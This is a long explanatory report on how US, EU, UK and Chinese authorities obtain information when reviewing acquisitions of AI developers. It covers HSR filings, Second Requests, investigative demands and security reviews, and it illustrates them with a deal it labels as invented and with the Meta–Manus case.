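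By the government's own estimate, the old form took 37 hours on average and the new one 105. At $583 an hour, the 68 extra hours cost $39,644 per filing, or $139.3 million a year across the 3,515 filings of fiscal year 2023. The Chamber thought this was far too low. Its study of the 2023 proposal had found 242 extra hours per deal, while the official estimate for the same proposal was 107. The judge did not need to settle the dispute, because the government's lower figure was enough to decide the case.

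The FTC claimed that the new form would catch harmful mergers and save staff time. Its lawyer, asked repeatedly, could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the form would have prevented. The agency cited a study of hospital mergers that had raised prices, but it had issued Second Requests for those mergers, so the old form had already drawn attention to them. As for staff time, about 92% of reported deals lead to no investigation, and only about 3% lead to a Second Request. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas held that the FTC had not justified imposing costs on every filer for the sake of so few deals.

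The FTC called the demand for a past example "insanely lofty". It has a point, since staff who clear a deal for lack of information may never find out what they missed. The judge's other criticism is harder to answer. The agency said it had identified information that would have changed its decisions in earlier investigations, but it did not name the deals or the information. In March 2026 it asked the public for "examples of potentially anticompetitive transactions that may have escaped identification", which it would have had less need to do if it already had strong examples of its own.

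Business groups had made a similar complaint before the rule was final. The National Association of Manufacturers wrote that the proposed rule would treat every reportable deal as deserving scrutiny far beyond any risk it posed. An association of farmer cooperatives said the proposal went further than the agencies usually go in an informal investigation. By contrast, an article in the National Law Review (2026) argues that the expense of extra information is finite, while the harm from an anticompetitive acquisition can last for decades. Neither argument settles the value of a particular question, which depends on how often the answer would change a decision.

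The ruling leaves some room for a question about AI. Much of the judge's objection was to imposing costs on thousands of filers for information useful in a few cases. A question about training compute that only AI developers had to answer would add no cost for nearly all filers. The FTC has asked whether it could limit extra requirements to certain types of deal or filer. The FTC would still need evidence that the answers would help.

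The longer form stayed in use for a few weeks after the ruling. On 17 February the FTC asked the judge to suspend the decision, arguing that the Chamber had no standing to sue and that the judge had applied the wrong standard of proof, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). The judge refused the next day. The Fifth Circuit appeals court granted a temporary suspension on 19 February but refused a longer one on 19 March. The old form returned immediately. FBT Gibbons' *HSR Process Reversion* (2026) describes the refusal as a possible sign that the appeal judges will uphold the ruling. The FTC (2026) still accepts the longer form from companies that choose it.

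On 26 May the appeals court paused the case at the FTC's request. Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026) reports that the pause runs to 31 December 2026 and that the agency aims to publish any new proposal by then. The Chamber has already objected that the agencies cannot build a new rule on a form that a court has found unlawful, according to the National Law Review's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026). There was still no sign of the proposal in the first days of December. Even if it appears before the new year, it will come too late for a deal filed in March 2027.

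### Longer talks in Brussels and London

The European Commission's standard notification, Form CO, is much longer than either US form. The parties explain the economic reasons for the deal, propose market definitions and supply detailed data for every "affected market", meaning one where the two companies compete and have a combined share of at least 20%, or where one could supply the other and either has a share of at least 30%. Overlaps include products in development. The parties also attach minutes of board meetings that discussed the deal and, for affected markets, two years of board-level analysis. The UK's Merger Notice covers much of the same ground, including internal documents that the companies wrote before the deal was in prospect.

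Neither form has a heading for training compute or safety testing, but European and British staff can usually ask about them before the deadline starts to run. The parties send a draft, the case team replies with questions, and the parties revise it, sometimes several times. The first phase begins only when the notification is complete, so a developer that refuses to say how its spending on chips compares with its rivals' risks a longer wait.

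In the US, the 30 days begin once both companies have filed what the form requires, even if staff want much more information. The European method also has a drawback, because no law limits how long the talks can last.

The US agencies may not learn from the filing that these talks are under way. Under the current form, the parties may choose whether to name the foreign authorities they have notified or plan to notify. The expanded form required the names and the dates. Washington and Colorado now require certain companies to send state officials a copy of the US filing, but the copy leaves out the same information.

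### Voluntary requests and second filings

US agency staff who want more information in the first 30 days usually send a **voluntary access letter**. A typical letter asks about recent business plans, competing products and the largest customers, and requests those customers' contact details. For an AI developer, staff can also ask about the compute behind its latest models and request its internal safety test reports and main access contracts. They can also talk to the developer's rivals and customers, who may know whether other suppliers are realistic alternatives.

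The companies can refuse to answer, but most have good reason to cooperate because a useful reply may prevent a Second Request. Squire Patton Boggs advises parties to riskier deals to offer focused extra detail with the filing, and says staff are most likely to ask for more when the companies overlap or one supplies the other. Both are true of the hypothetical deal. Companies that reply can still leave out a sensitive training record without breaking any rule.

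Voluntary letters also came up in the court case, where the Chamber argued that the FTC could question the few companies that raised concerns instead of making everyone file more. The FTC answered that staff need the information first to know whom to question. That answer is more persuasive for small AI deals than for large ones. A cloud company's purchase of an obscure developer, reported under an unrelated industry code, might give staff no reason to write a letter, while a $5 billion purchase would be in the news before the filing arrived.

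Thirty days is often too short for the letter, the reply and the follow-up calls. FTC rules therefore let the buyer withdraw its filing and refile once without paying a second fee, if it refiles within two business days. The waiting period then restarts, and the buyer must add any new deal documents covered by Items 4(c) and 4(d). Buyers do this to give staff another month, hoping to avoid a Second Request, which usually takes far longer. The FTC said one benefit of the expanded form was that fewer companies would need to file twice.

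### The invented deal on day 30

Suppose the FTC takes the case on 9 March 2027 and sends both parties a letter the next day. The developer replies on 22 March. It names its ten largest customers, encloses four of their contracts and says it spent $600 million on chips in 2026. It declines to disclose the compute for individual models, calling it a trade secret, and refers staff to its published safety reports. The cloud company sends two business plans and no contracts. These details and the contents of the attachments below are invented.

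| Subject | What the reviewer has on 31 March | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The deal | Price, signed agreement, planned closing date, board papers | Schedules listing the developer's contracts |
| The two businesses | US revenue by industry code; a shared code for software publishing | Each company's sales of access to AI models |
| Training compute | The $600 million total; a buyer's estimate that using its own chips would save $150 million a year | The share spent on training; compute for any model; whether another cloud could supply as much |
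| Safety testing | Public reports; a line in the sale memorandum that banks chose the developer for its safeguards | Internal results, test conditions, known failures |
| Access arrangements | Ten customers' names and four contracts | The other six contracts; the chip contract; the buyer's plans for customers that compete with it |

The sale memorandum's line about the banks gives the reviewer a reason to look further, but such memoranda are written to attract buyers, and the developer still holds the test results that would support the line. The missing chip contract matters more, because a developer that could not move to another cloud provider was hardly independent of the buyer before the deal.

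The cloud company withdraws its filing on Wednesday 31 March and files again on Friday 2 April. The thirtieth day after that is a Sunday, so the FTC now has until Monday 3 May to issue a Second Request.

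## Compelling documents during a review

Suppose the FTC still lacks the hypothetical developer's compute figures, test results and chip contract as the extra month runs out. On Monday 3 May 2027, it sends each party a Second Request. Unlike the voluntary letter in March, the Second Request prevents the deal from closing until both companies have answered. According to Mondaq, the agencies issued 41 Second Requests for the 1,944 deals reported in fiscal year 2025, or about one in 47.

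### Who can send a Second Request, and the relevance test

The HSR Act lets either the FTC or the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division demand more material, through a "Second Request", before the first waiting period ends. Only one of them does so in any deal (International Competition Network, 2018). The agency can send the request to the companies that had to file and to their officers, directors, partners, agents and employees, but it cannot use one to question others, such as a bank that buys from the developer or a rival cloud provider.

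Congress lets the agency demand material "relevant to the proposed acquisition", which is a loose standard. The Texas ruling relied on a stricter phrase, "necessary and appropriate", that applies to the filing form, so the ruling should do little to limit Second Requests. Second Requests also go only to companies whose deal has already prompted questions.

Relevance here means relevance to competition, so worry about a model is a poor reason to demand the developer's safety tests. In the invented deal, a better reason is to check the sale memorandum's claim that banks chose the developer for its safeguards. The results would also help show whether the cloud company's own models would be an acceptable substitute. Requests for compute figures and access contracts need a similar link to competition. Staff who record that link for each question will have an answer ready if a company objects.

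### What a Second Request contains

Each agency publishes a model request that staff adapt to the deal. The Department of Justice's *Model Second Request* (2025) has 56 numbered demands, some only for certain industries, and the FTC's *Model Second Request* (2024) has 31.

Most of the demands apply to a "Relevant Product", which FTC staff specify. In the hypothetical deal, the FTC should list both access to AI models and chip rental. If it lists only model access, most of the request will not cover the cloud company's chip rental business or any plans for the other model developers that rent chips from it.

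With that done, several of the FTC's standard demands would produce useful material about an AI developer:

- **Plans and budgets.** The company must submit documents on its strategy, research and development, and financial projections. These would include the developer's plans for its next model and its chip budget.
- **The cost of entry.** The company must say what a newcomer would need, how long it would take and how much of the money the newcomer could never recover. It must also submit its documents on "Minimum Viable Scale", the smallest output at which average cost equals the current price.
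- **Contracts.** Staff can ask for a sample contract for each type of customer.
- **Plans for after the deal.** Each company must describe every planned change to the two businesses, and submit documents about plans to discontinue research or products. A cloud company that meant to retire the developer's models would probably have written something about it.
- **Board papers.** The company must submit everything its board received about the product, whoever's files it is in.
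- **Other possible deals.** Documents on other sales or alliances the company considered would show whether the developer had another buyer.

The model requests were designed for older industries. The FTC's demand about facilities covers "nameplate and practical capacity" and the number of shifts. A data centre operator could answer with the number of chips it runs and the share in use, but only if staff explain that they want those figures. Neither model request mentions training compute or safety testing, so staff have to write those questions themselves. The FTC has adapted its model request to an industry before. Its *Bureaus of Competition and Economics release model retail Second Request* announced a version for retail deals, which dropped some standard questions and added others.

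Unless staff specify otherwise, the standard definition of "documents" excludes purchase orders, engineering blueprints and similar papers, along with invoices that are not in electronic form. A developer could therefore withhold its orders for chips while handing over its electronic invoices for renting them. Staff who want to work out how much computing the developer bought should lift the exclusion in the request itself.

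### Whose files, which dates and which search terms

As written, a Second Request requires a search of the whole company, including foreign subsidiaries and any business in which it holds at least 25%, but in practice the two sides negotiate. Under both model requests, companies are to send organisation charts early so that agency staff can choose **custodians**, the employees whose files the company will search. Under the FTC's model, they are also to send a list of databases early. Any change to the request counts only if the agency agrees in writing.

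The Justice Department's previous model agreement suggested about 20 custodians, with the right to add 5 more, according to the law firm Morrison & Foerster. The July 2026 version leaves the number blank.

Suppose the invented developer's lawyers offer 15 custodians, mostly executives and sales managers. Their files will contain summaries of training runs and safety tests, but few of the underlying results. The FTC asks for 22, and the additions include the engineer who books computing time, the head of the safety testing team and the manager who negotiates access for companies that compete with the buyer. People like these are a good use of a limited number of custodians, because the FTC will receive the board papers anyway.

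A training system writes its records to shared storage, so they may not belong to any one employee or appear in anyone's mailbox. The Department of Justice's model timing agreement (2026) applies its custodian limit only to documents, so each company must still produce responsive data and other shared records wherever they are.

However, a clause in the same agreement could undo much of the benefit by releasing both sides from preserving, or producing in discovery, "server, system, or network logs". The clause is among the terms for a court case, and it saves most companies the cost of storing technical records that nobody will read. But an AI developer could argue that the log of a training run is a system log, and that log may be the best record made at the time of how many chips ran and for how long. Staff reviewing an AI deal should add an exception for training and testing logs before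 they sign.

The agencies' default start dates also differ. For a request issued on 3 May 2027, the FTC's model request would cover documents from 1 January 2025. The Justice Department's would cover documents created, altered or received since 3 May 2025, two years before the request. If the developer planned its main AI model in February 2025, the FTC would receive the planning papers by default and the Justice Department might not. Both model requests go back further for databases, to 1 January 2024 in this example.

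The FTC's model also sets an end date, requiring only documents dated up to 45 days before the company finishes complying. If the developer finishes on 1 October 2027, it need not produce a safety test dated 20 August. Because AI developers release models every few months, the missing weeks could cover the product the buyer cares about most. Staff can shorten the gap. The FTC's model already suggests an optional 21-day cut-off for documents about competition and about the deal.

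Companies usually find documents with search terms or with software that learns to sort them. The company must first describe its method in writing. If it uses search terms, it must supply the proposed list, a count of how often each term appears and a glossary of company terminology. The glossary deserves early attention in an AI deal because developers often use code names for unreleased models, and agency staff who don't know the names could approve a search that misses those models. If the company uses sorting software, staff can check samples of the documents the software marked as irrelevant.

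Both models cover chat messages and shared workspaces as well as email. The FTC's model also treats an employee's own phone as within the company's control if it holds responsive messages.

### Certifying compliance, and the second wait

When a company has finished answering, the company official in charge of the response signs a certificate that the answers are true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. The company also agrees that the agency may use copies instead of originals in court.

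No rule sets a date for supplying the additional information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional information shall be supplied within reasonable time* adds little beyond what its title states. The companies decide how quickly to respond, and the pressure to do so comes from their own wish to close the deal. According to another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the second waiting period begins only once the agency has answers from everyone it asked. In the invented deal, the developer certifies on 10 September 2027 and the cloud company on 1 October. The 30 days run from 1 October and end on a Sunday, so the period extends to Monday 1 November.

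The HSR Act requires substantial compliance, not perfect compliance. A company that cannot or will not supply everything may hand over the rest with a statement of its reasons, and the waiting period can still start to run. The invented developer might leave out the compute figures for an unreleased model in this way. If the agency thinks the gap is too large, it can go to a federal district court. The court may order the company to comply, and if it finds a substantial failure, it must extend the waiting period until the company does.

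The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to make a company supply more information. In 2004 the FTC authorised its staff to sue the coal producer Arch Coal on this ground. Arch Coal withdrew its certificate and supplied more information before the staff filed the complaint, according to *After Responding to the Second Request*. The next year the FTC did sue the video rental chain Blockbuster, which was trying to buy a rival, over pricing data that the agency called incomplete and inaccurate.

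Thirty days is a short time to read what Chambers describes as typically millions of pages, so staff ask for a **timing agreement**, in which the companies promise to wait longer in return for a narrower search or fewer interviews. Under the FTC's model, the companies agree not to close for 60 to 90 days after certifying, which the agency calls a benchmark, not an upper limit. They also agree to give 30 days' notice before they certify and again before they close. The Justice Department's July 2026 model sets a wait of 60 days, down from 90, and offers an optional faster track that starts with the documents most likely to settle the matter.

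A timing agreement is a contract that companies can refuse to sign, and it does not change the statutory period. Morrison & Foerster reports that the earlier negotiations had become so burdensome that many companies chose to comply in full without an agreement, which left the agency only the 30 days. A well-funded buyer of an AI developer might do the same, particularly if it expects the reviewers to have trouble understanding the technical records.

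The Justice Department's model timing agreement requires the companies to produce detailed data 45 days before certifying compliance and most documents 30 days before. They must also make employees available to explain the data, on five days' notice where possible. An engineer who can say whether a compute figure includes failed runs and small experiments may be more useful than many more documents.

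The agreement also sets a timetable for complaints about gaps. Staff have 20 days after certification to tell a company what is missing, and the company has 5 days to supply it or disagree. Staff then have 7 days to send a formal notice. If they miss that deadline, they can no longer use the gap to delay the deal. If the company has to send more, the waiting period restarts on the day it does so. Staff therefore need to check the compute and safety answers in those first 20 days.

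The hypothetical cloud company and developer agree to wait 90 days after certification. The earliest they can close is 30 December 2027, ten months after their first filing.

### When a company says the request goes too far

Under the HSR Act, each agency must appoint a senior official with no direct responsibility for the case to hear objections. A company can argue that a request is unreasonably cumulative, unduly burdensome or duplicative, or that it has already substantially complied.

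At the FTC, the General Counsel decides the appeal. The company must first try to settle the matter with the lead attorney and a supervisor, then send a letter of no more than two pages. A conference follows within 7 business days, each side may file a five-page brief, and the General Counsel decides within 3 business days of the conference. The process takes about two weeks, and the company must agree not to claim compliance while the appeal is pending.

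Reviewers should expect trade secrecy to be AI developers' most common objection, but it is not one of the listed grounds for objecting. The HSR Act instead bars the agencies from making the material public, with exceptions for court and administrative proceedings and for Congress. The exception for proceedings gives the developer reason to worry. If the FTC sues to block the deal, the compute figures may become evidence, and the developer will need the judge to seal them.

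### US demands that need no filing

The HSR Act leaves the agencies' other powers intact. The agencies can use those powers alongside a Second Request, or for a deal that nobody had to report.

A **civil investigative demand** can require documents, written answers or testimony. The Justice Department may send one to anyone it has reason to believe holds relevant material, but only before it goes to court. At the FTC, the commissioners must first pass a resolution authorising compulsory demands for a type of investigation. A single commissioner can then sign the demand, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023).

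For AI, the FTC already has such a resolution. The commissioners approved it 3-0 in November 2023, and it lasts ten years. It covers non-public investigations into products and services that use AI or are claimed to. In its announcement, the FTC mentioned competition as well as fraud, including the risk that one or a few companies might control the essential inputs. If the invented deal consisted of a licence and a round of hiring, staff could prepare a demand as soon as they read the news and would need one signature to send it.

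An FTC demand for documents must set a reasonable deadline for a reply. The company must meet FTC staff within 14 days and bring someone who understands its records. It may ask the Commission to limit or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts usually do so if the investigation is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. A cooperative company may answer within weeks, but going to court can take months.

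**Subpoenas** let the FTC demand documents and call witnesses to testify under oath. The agency can also question a company, which must choose someone to testify about whatever it knows or can reasonably find out. The answers bind the company. This prevents a chief executive from saying that only the engineers know how much compute a model took. The Justice Department obtains the same kind of testimony through civil investigative demands. Its model timing agreement allows seven hours with most witnesses and fourteen with a few.

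Testimony is especially useful after a licence-and-hire deal, because staff can question engineers now at the buyer about their work for their previous employer.

Besides documents and testimony, the FTC's rules let the agency compel a company to hand over electronic media "for inspection, copying, testing, or sampling". Model weights are data on electronic media, so the rule seems broad enough to cover the model itself. Demanding the model would raise hard security questions, and a developer would probably fight the demand in court. A demand for a supervised test on the developer's own machines would be easier to defend.

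A **6(b) order** requires a company to file a written report or answer specific questions. The FTC has used these orders mainly for studies, including its 2024 study of AI partnerships and its 2025 study of companion chatbots. Its rules also allow it to use them to investigate a particular deal. The Justice Department has no equivalent.

A 6(b) study is slow, which makes it a poor way to decide on one deal. The 2024 orders gave the companies 45 days to answer, and the staff report came out a year after the orders. If the FTC wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions in a general study, it also needs clearance from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act. A study can still help reviewers of later deals, because the agency learns how an industry keeps its records and which questions companies can answer.

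None of these tools stops a deal from closing. An agency needs a court order or the companies' consent for that. The FTC's model timing agreement of February 2019 provides for consent, and it applies to Second Requests or a "commensurate request for non-reportable mergers" (FTC, 2019). Companies that fear a lawsuit might accept such an agreement. In the licence-and-hire version of the invented deal, however, there would be nothing left to delay.

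### Information requests in the EU

The European Commission's power comes from Article 11 of the EU Merger Regulation. It covers the merging companies and also other businesses and trade associations. The Commission can ask in two ways:

- In a **simple request**, the Commission states its purpose, the information it wants and a time limit. The recipient has no duty to answer, but it risks a fine if it answers incorrectly or misleadingly.
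- In a **request by decision**, the Commission orders the recipient to answer. It can fine a company that does not, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court.

The Commission normally begins with a simple request. The merging companies have a strong reason to answer on time. If one of them misses the time limit and the Commission has to follow up with a decision, the review deadline is suspended from the end of the original time limit until the Commission has a complete and correct answer.

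Suppose the first phase is under way in June 2027, and the Commission asks the invented developer for its ten largest access contracts by Monday 7 June. The developer sends four. The Commission adopts a decision on 14 June and receives the other six contracts on 28 June. The clock stops for 15 working days, more than half the length of a normal first phase. The developer gains nothing, since the deal cannot close in the meantime.

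No rule limits how long a suspension can last. In 2019 the Commission suspended the deadline for its in-depth review of Boeing's bid for Embraer's commercial aircraft business. It had still not reached a decision when Boeing withdrew in April 2020.

The legal test is whether the information is "necessary" for the Commission's work. The EU courts give the Commission considerable discretion in judging this, so the test may be less strict than it sounds beside the American test of relevance. The courts are stricter about whether the Commission has explained its request. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled several demands to cement makers in a cartel case because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely for the companies to tell why it wanted the information. A court could also annul a request for "all safety evaluations" if the Commission did not explain how they bear on competition.

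The Commission has less power over witnesses than the US agencies do. In a merger case, it can interview only people who consent. It can inspect a company's premises but rarely does so in merger reviews. Written questions therefore matter more on technical subjects, because the Commission cannot make anyone explain an unclear answer in person.

### Section 109 notices in the UK

Section 109 of the Enterprise Act 2002 lets the CMA require a person to produce documents, attend and give evidence, or supply information. The notice must state its purpose, the deadline and the consequences of ignoring it. The CMA can use the power while it is still considering whether to order an in-depth investigation, even if nobody notified it of the deal. That makes it the most useful European tool against a licence-and-hire deal.

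The power extends to estimates and forecasts, so a developer that never calculated the total compute used to develop a model can receive a notice requiring it to estimate the figure. The US model requests similarly require a company without exact records to give its best estimate and explain how it arrived at it.

If the merging companies answer late, the CMA can extend its deadlines, including the one of about 1 July 2027 in the licence-and-hire version of the invented deal. If the cloud company owes an answer on 14 May and delivers it on 4 June, the CMA can add three weeks, which moves that deadline to about 22 July. The CMA can't extend its deadlines because a customer or rival answers late.

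A section 109 notice does not prevent a deal from closing. The CMA uses separate orders to keep the two businesses apart while it investigates. Since January 2025 it has had an express power to send these notices abroad, to the merging companies and to others with a sufficient connection to the UK.

### Demands on suppliers, customers and rivals

According to Applied Antitrust's course materials, *The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (2026), US agencies can obtain non-public information from other companies in the industry as well as from the parties. They can ask for it informally or use subpoenas and civil investigative demands. The European Commission and the CMA can use the same powers on outsiders as on the parties.

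In the invented deal, outsiders hold some of the facts that the parties have not supplied:

- **Rival clouds** know whether the developer ever asked them for a quote, and how many chips they could have provided. That would help to answer whether the developer could have left the buyer.
- **The banks** know why they chose the developer, and their procurement files may include the other models they considered.
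- **Other model developers** that rent chips from the cloud company know how it has treated them so far.
- **Outside testers** may hold safety results and other evidence that the developer did not publish, as METR did at Anthropic.

A confidentiality clause generally does not excuse a company from answering a compulsory demand. Some outsiders therefore prefer a demand to a voluntary request, because an outside tester that volunteered a client's results might breach its contract. A bank that relies on the cloud company for its own systems may also prefer a demand so that it can say it had no choice.

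The reviewer has to allow for outsiders' own interests. A rival cloud may exaggerate the harm because it wanted to buy the developer itself, and a customer that depends on the buyer may understate it. Documents written before the deal became public are the best protection against both, so a demand to a rival cloud should ask for its sales records about the developer as well as its opinion of the merger.

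### Legal privilege and documents held abroad

Companies may withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. In the US and UK, this includes in-house lawyers when they are giving legal advice. In EU competition cases, the protection covers only independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* in 2010.

Suppose that the invented developer's in-house counsel wrote a memo about a safeguard that kept failing. The company could withhold the memo in Washington and London but not in Brussels. The FTC might still get it, because the agency's model second request includes an optional demand for everything the companies give to foreign authorities. The developer would then have to argue that obeying an order in Brussels did not waive its privilege.

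Privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a developer cannot shield its test results by copying a lawyer on the email. Tests commissioned by a law firm are a harder case. A US court considered a similar question after hackers breached the bank Capital One in 2019. The bank's law firm had hired a security company to investigate, and the bank refused to give the report to customers who were suing it. In 2020 the court ordered the bank to hand it over, partly because the bank already had a contract with the security company and would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. By that reasoning, safety tests that a developer runs before every release are unlikely to be protected, even if a law firm commissioned them. An investigation of a single incident, done to prepare for a lawsuit, is more likely to be protected.

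Both US models require the companies to log every protected document they withhold, except papers that stayed within their outside law firm. The log must give each document's authors, recipients and date, describe its subject, and state the legal basis for withholding it. If a log listed forty reports from the safety testing team in one month, the reviewer would know what to ask witnesses about, even without seeing the reports.

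US demands extend to any document a company controls, wherever it is held, so storing training records on a server in another country does not exempt them. The model requests cover a company's foreign parents and subsidiaries, and the company must translate foreign-language documents into English.

Foreign law may be an obstacle to producing documents. China's Data Security Law of 2021, for example, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), which involved a French law, the US Supreme Court held that such laws do not remove a US court's power to order production, though judges weigh the foreign country's interests. In a merger review, if the missing records are important enough, the company cannot certify substantial compliance and the deal is delayed. A foreign supplier or customer with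 no US business is not under this pressure, so a reviewer may have to do without its records or seek help from the authority in its home country.

### The tools compared

| Tool | Trigger | Who must answer | Deadline | Effect on closing | Use in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Request (US) | An HSR filing; the agency must act before the first waiting period ends | The companies that filed, and their officers, staff and agents | None fixed; a "reasonable time" | Bars closing until both comply, then usually for 30 days | The agency can use the material to seek an injunction |
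| Civil investigative demand (US) | An investigation; the FTC also needs a resolution | Anyone with relevant material | Set in the demand | None | Usable as evidence; a court must enforce it if the recipient refuses |
| FTC subpoena | An investigation and a resolution | Witnesses, and holders of documents | Set in the subpoena | None | Same as for a civil investigative demand |
| 6(b) order (FTC) | A study or an investigation | The companies named in the order | Set in the order; 45 days in the 2024 AI study | None | Mainly supports studies, but the FTC can use the answers in a case |
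| Simple request (EU) | A deal the Commission can review | Merging companies and others, but with no duty to reply | Set in the request | None by itself; closing is already barred until clearance | The Commission relies on it in its own decision, which the EU courts can review |
| Request by decision (EU) | Usually a late or incomplete answer to a simple request | The companies named in the decision | Set in the decision | Suspends the review deadline if a merging company was at fault, so clearance comes later | Same as for a simple request; the recipient can also challenge the demand itself |
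| Section 109 notice (UK) | A merger the CMA is investigating, notified or not | Any person, with limits for those abroad | Set in the notice | None by itself; a late answer from the parties can extend the CMA's deadlines | The CMA relies on it in its own decision, which the Competition Appeal Tribunal can review |

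## What national security reviewers and AI regulators already collect

By May 2027 the FTC has demanded the invented developer's compute figures, test results and chip contract, but other public authorities may already hold some of the same facts. National security reviewers study the technology in a deal, and AI laws require developers to record how they trained and tested their models. Many of these records exist before the two companies sign anything, so a developer can easily hand over copies. It is much harder for the FTC to get them from another authority, because most of the laws involved require officials to keep the information secret and limit what they may use it for.

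### Security reviews in the US, the UK and China

The **Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)**, which the Treasury chairs, reviews deals that give a foreign buyer control of a US business. It can also review smaller foreign stakes in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data, if the investor gets a board seat or access to non-public technical information. If both companies in the invented deal are American, CFIUS has no role and collects no information on it, whatever the developer's models can do.

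Foreign buyers can usually choose whether to file with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), but filing is compulsory for some deals, including many in which the buyer would need a US export licence to receive the target's technology. CFIUS has 45 days for a review and 45 more for an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide.

The notice must describe the target's products, export-control classifications, government contracts and plan for protecting its systems from cyberattack. In 2022 a presidential order told the committee to consider a deal's effect on US leadership in AI. Most questions specific to an AI developer come up after the parties file the notice, and they normally have three business days to answer. Staff can ask who could copy the model weights, or whether the developer's tests found that a model could help someone make a weapon.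 The question about weapons would be hard to justify in a merger review, where questions have to bear on competition.

These reviews may become lighter for some buyers. In February, the US Treasury Department (2026) asked the public how CFIUS could streamline its process, including through a "Known Investor Program".

The **UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021** applies to British as well as foreign buyers. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company that works in one of 17 sensitive areas in the UK, and a deal that closes without the required approval is void. The AI area, as originally defined, covers three uses: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. A general-purpose model can help with all three, so lawyers can argue either way about whether its developer is covered. Faegre Drinker's *The Intel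 Report* (2026) lists a recalibration of the UK's screening among the year's developments, so the parties should check the current definitions.

The government can also call in deals outside the 17 areas, up to five years after closing or six months after learning of the deal. It can require anyone to supply information or to attend and answer questions.

Unusually, the act covers assets as well as companies. A buyer gains control of an asset, such as software or a trade secret, when it acquires a new right to use it. The non-exclusive licence in the second version of the invented deal could therefore qualify, although the HSR Act does not cover it. In July 2022 the government used its power over assets to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. An American cloud company's licence would probably worry ministers less, and they would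 need a national security concern to act on it.

**China's security review** operates under measures in force since January 2021. The office that runs it is at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency. Foreign investors must report a planned investment in advance if it would give them control of a business in a sensitive field, which includes important information technology. They must submit an investment plan and explain how the deal affects national security, and the office can demand other material. The office's decision is final under Chinese law.

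| | CFIUS | UK government | China's review office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Foreign | Any | Foreign |
| Time allowed | 45 days, then 45, then 15 for the president | 30 working days, then 30, then 45 | 15 working days, then 30, then 60 or more |
| Likely questions about an AI developer | Who could reach the weights; export controls; cyber protection; government customers | Whether its work falls in a sensitive area; what the buyer would control or be able to use | What the buyer would control; whether technology or data would leave China |
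| Closed deals | The president can order a sale, with no time limit if the committee never cleared the deal | Call-in for up to five years | The office can order the parties to withdraw |
| Published reasons | Few; presidential orders give them briefly | A summary with each final order | None in the Manus case |

These reviewers' files may contain facts that a merger authority needs, such as a list of everyone with access to a model, even though none of the reviewers has to decide whether customers would lose a competing supplier.

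### Meta and Manus

The clearest recent case of a security reviewer undoing an AI deal is Meta's purchase of Manus, which sells an AI agent for tasks such as coding and market research. Manus's software runs on Western companies' models, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). Because Manus does not train its own models, it falls outside the usual meaning of an AI developer, and a reviewer would have had no training compute to ask about.

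A Chinese startup founded Manus, but in July 2025 the company closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. Crellin writes that the move let it get around US limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced its purchase of Manus for about $2 billion. Meta said that Manus would have "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and would stop operating in China.

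Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that Meta completed the deal before the end of December, but The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* puts the closing in early 2026. On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it and other departments would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. The Decoder reports that the NDRC and the antitrust authority also took part in the reviews, and that in March the authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country.

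On 27 April 2026, about four months after the deal was announced, the NDRC issued a one-line order prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw from it. According to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), the order did not name Meta or give any reasons. Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law".

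The order gave no reasons, so outsiders could only guess at the grounds. One lawyer in Caixin's coverage suggested that Manus's own software for planning tasks and calling tools might be on China's list of restricted technology exports, even without an underlying model. Another pointed to the competition risks of a large platform buying an AI service. Because several authorities had looked at the deal, a merger reviewer in another country could not tell from the order whether China had found a competition problem.

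A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was hard to unwind a finished deal, and that the order was mostly a warning to others and a bargaining chip before a summit between the Chinese and US presidents. The companies did unwind it. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June. *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again and that some user data would be deleted. The deletions covered certain users' data from 29 December onwards, the day Meta had announced the purchase.

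Manus formally resumed independent operations under its founding team on 1 September, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*). The separation had interrupted some users' access, and they had to back up and restore their own data. Yu (2026) reported in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* that the company had raised $500 million by mid-October.

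Manus became independent four months after the order, which is quick for a separation, and it was easier to separate than most model developers would be. It had been part of Meta only since the winter, its founders were still there to run it, and it owned no model that Meta could have copied. Meta had still built some of Manus's technology into its own products by the time of the order. A buyer that had already copied a developer's weights and moved the developer's engineers onto other projects would keep much of what it had paid for, even after an order to withdraw.

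### Outbound investment and the compute thresholds

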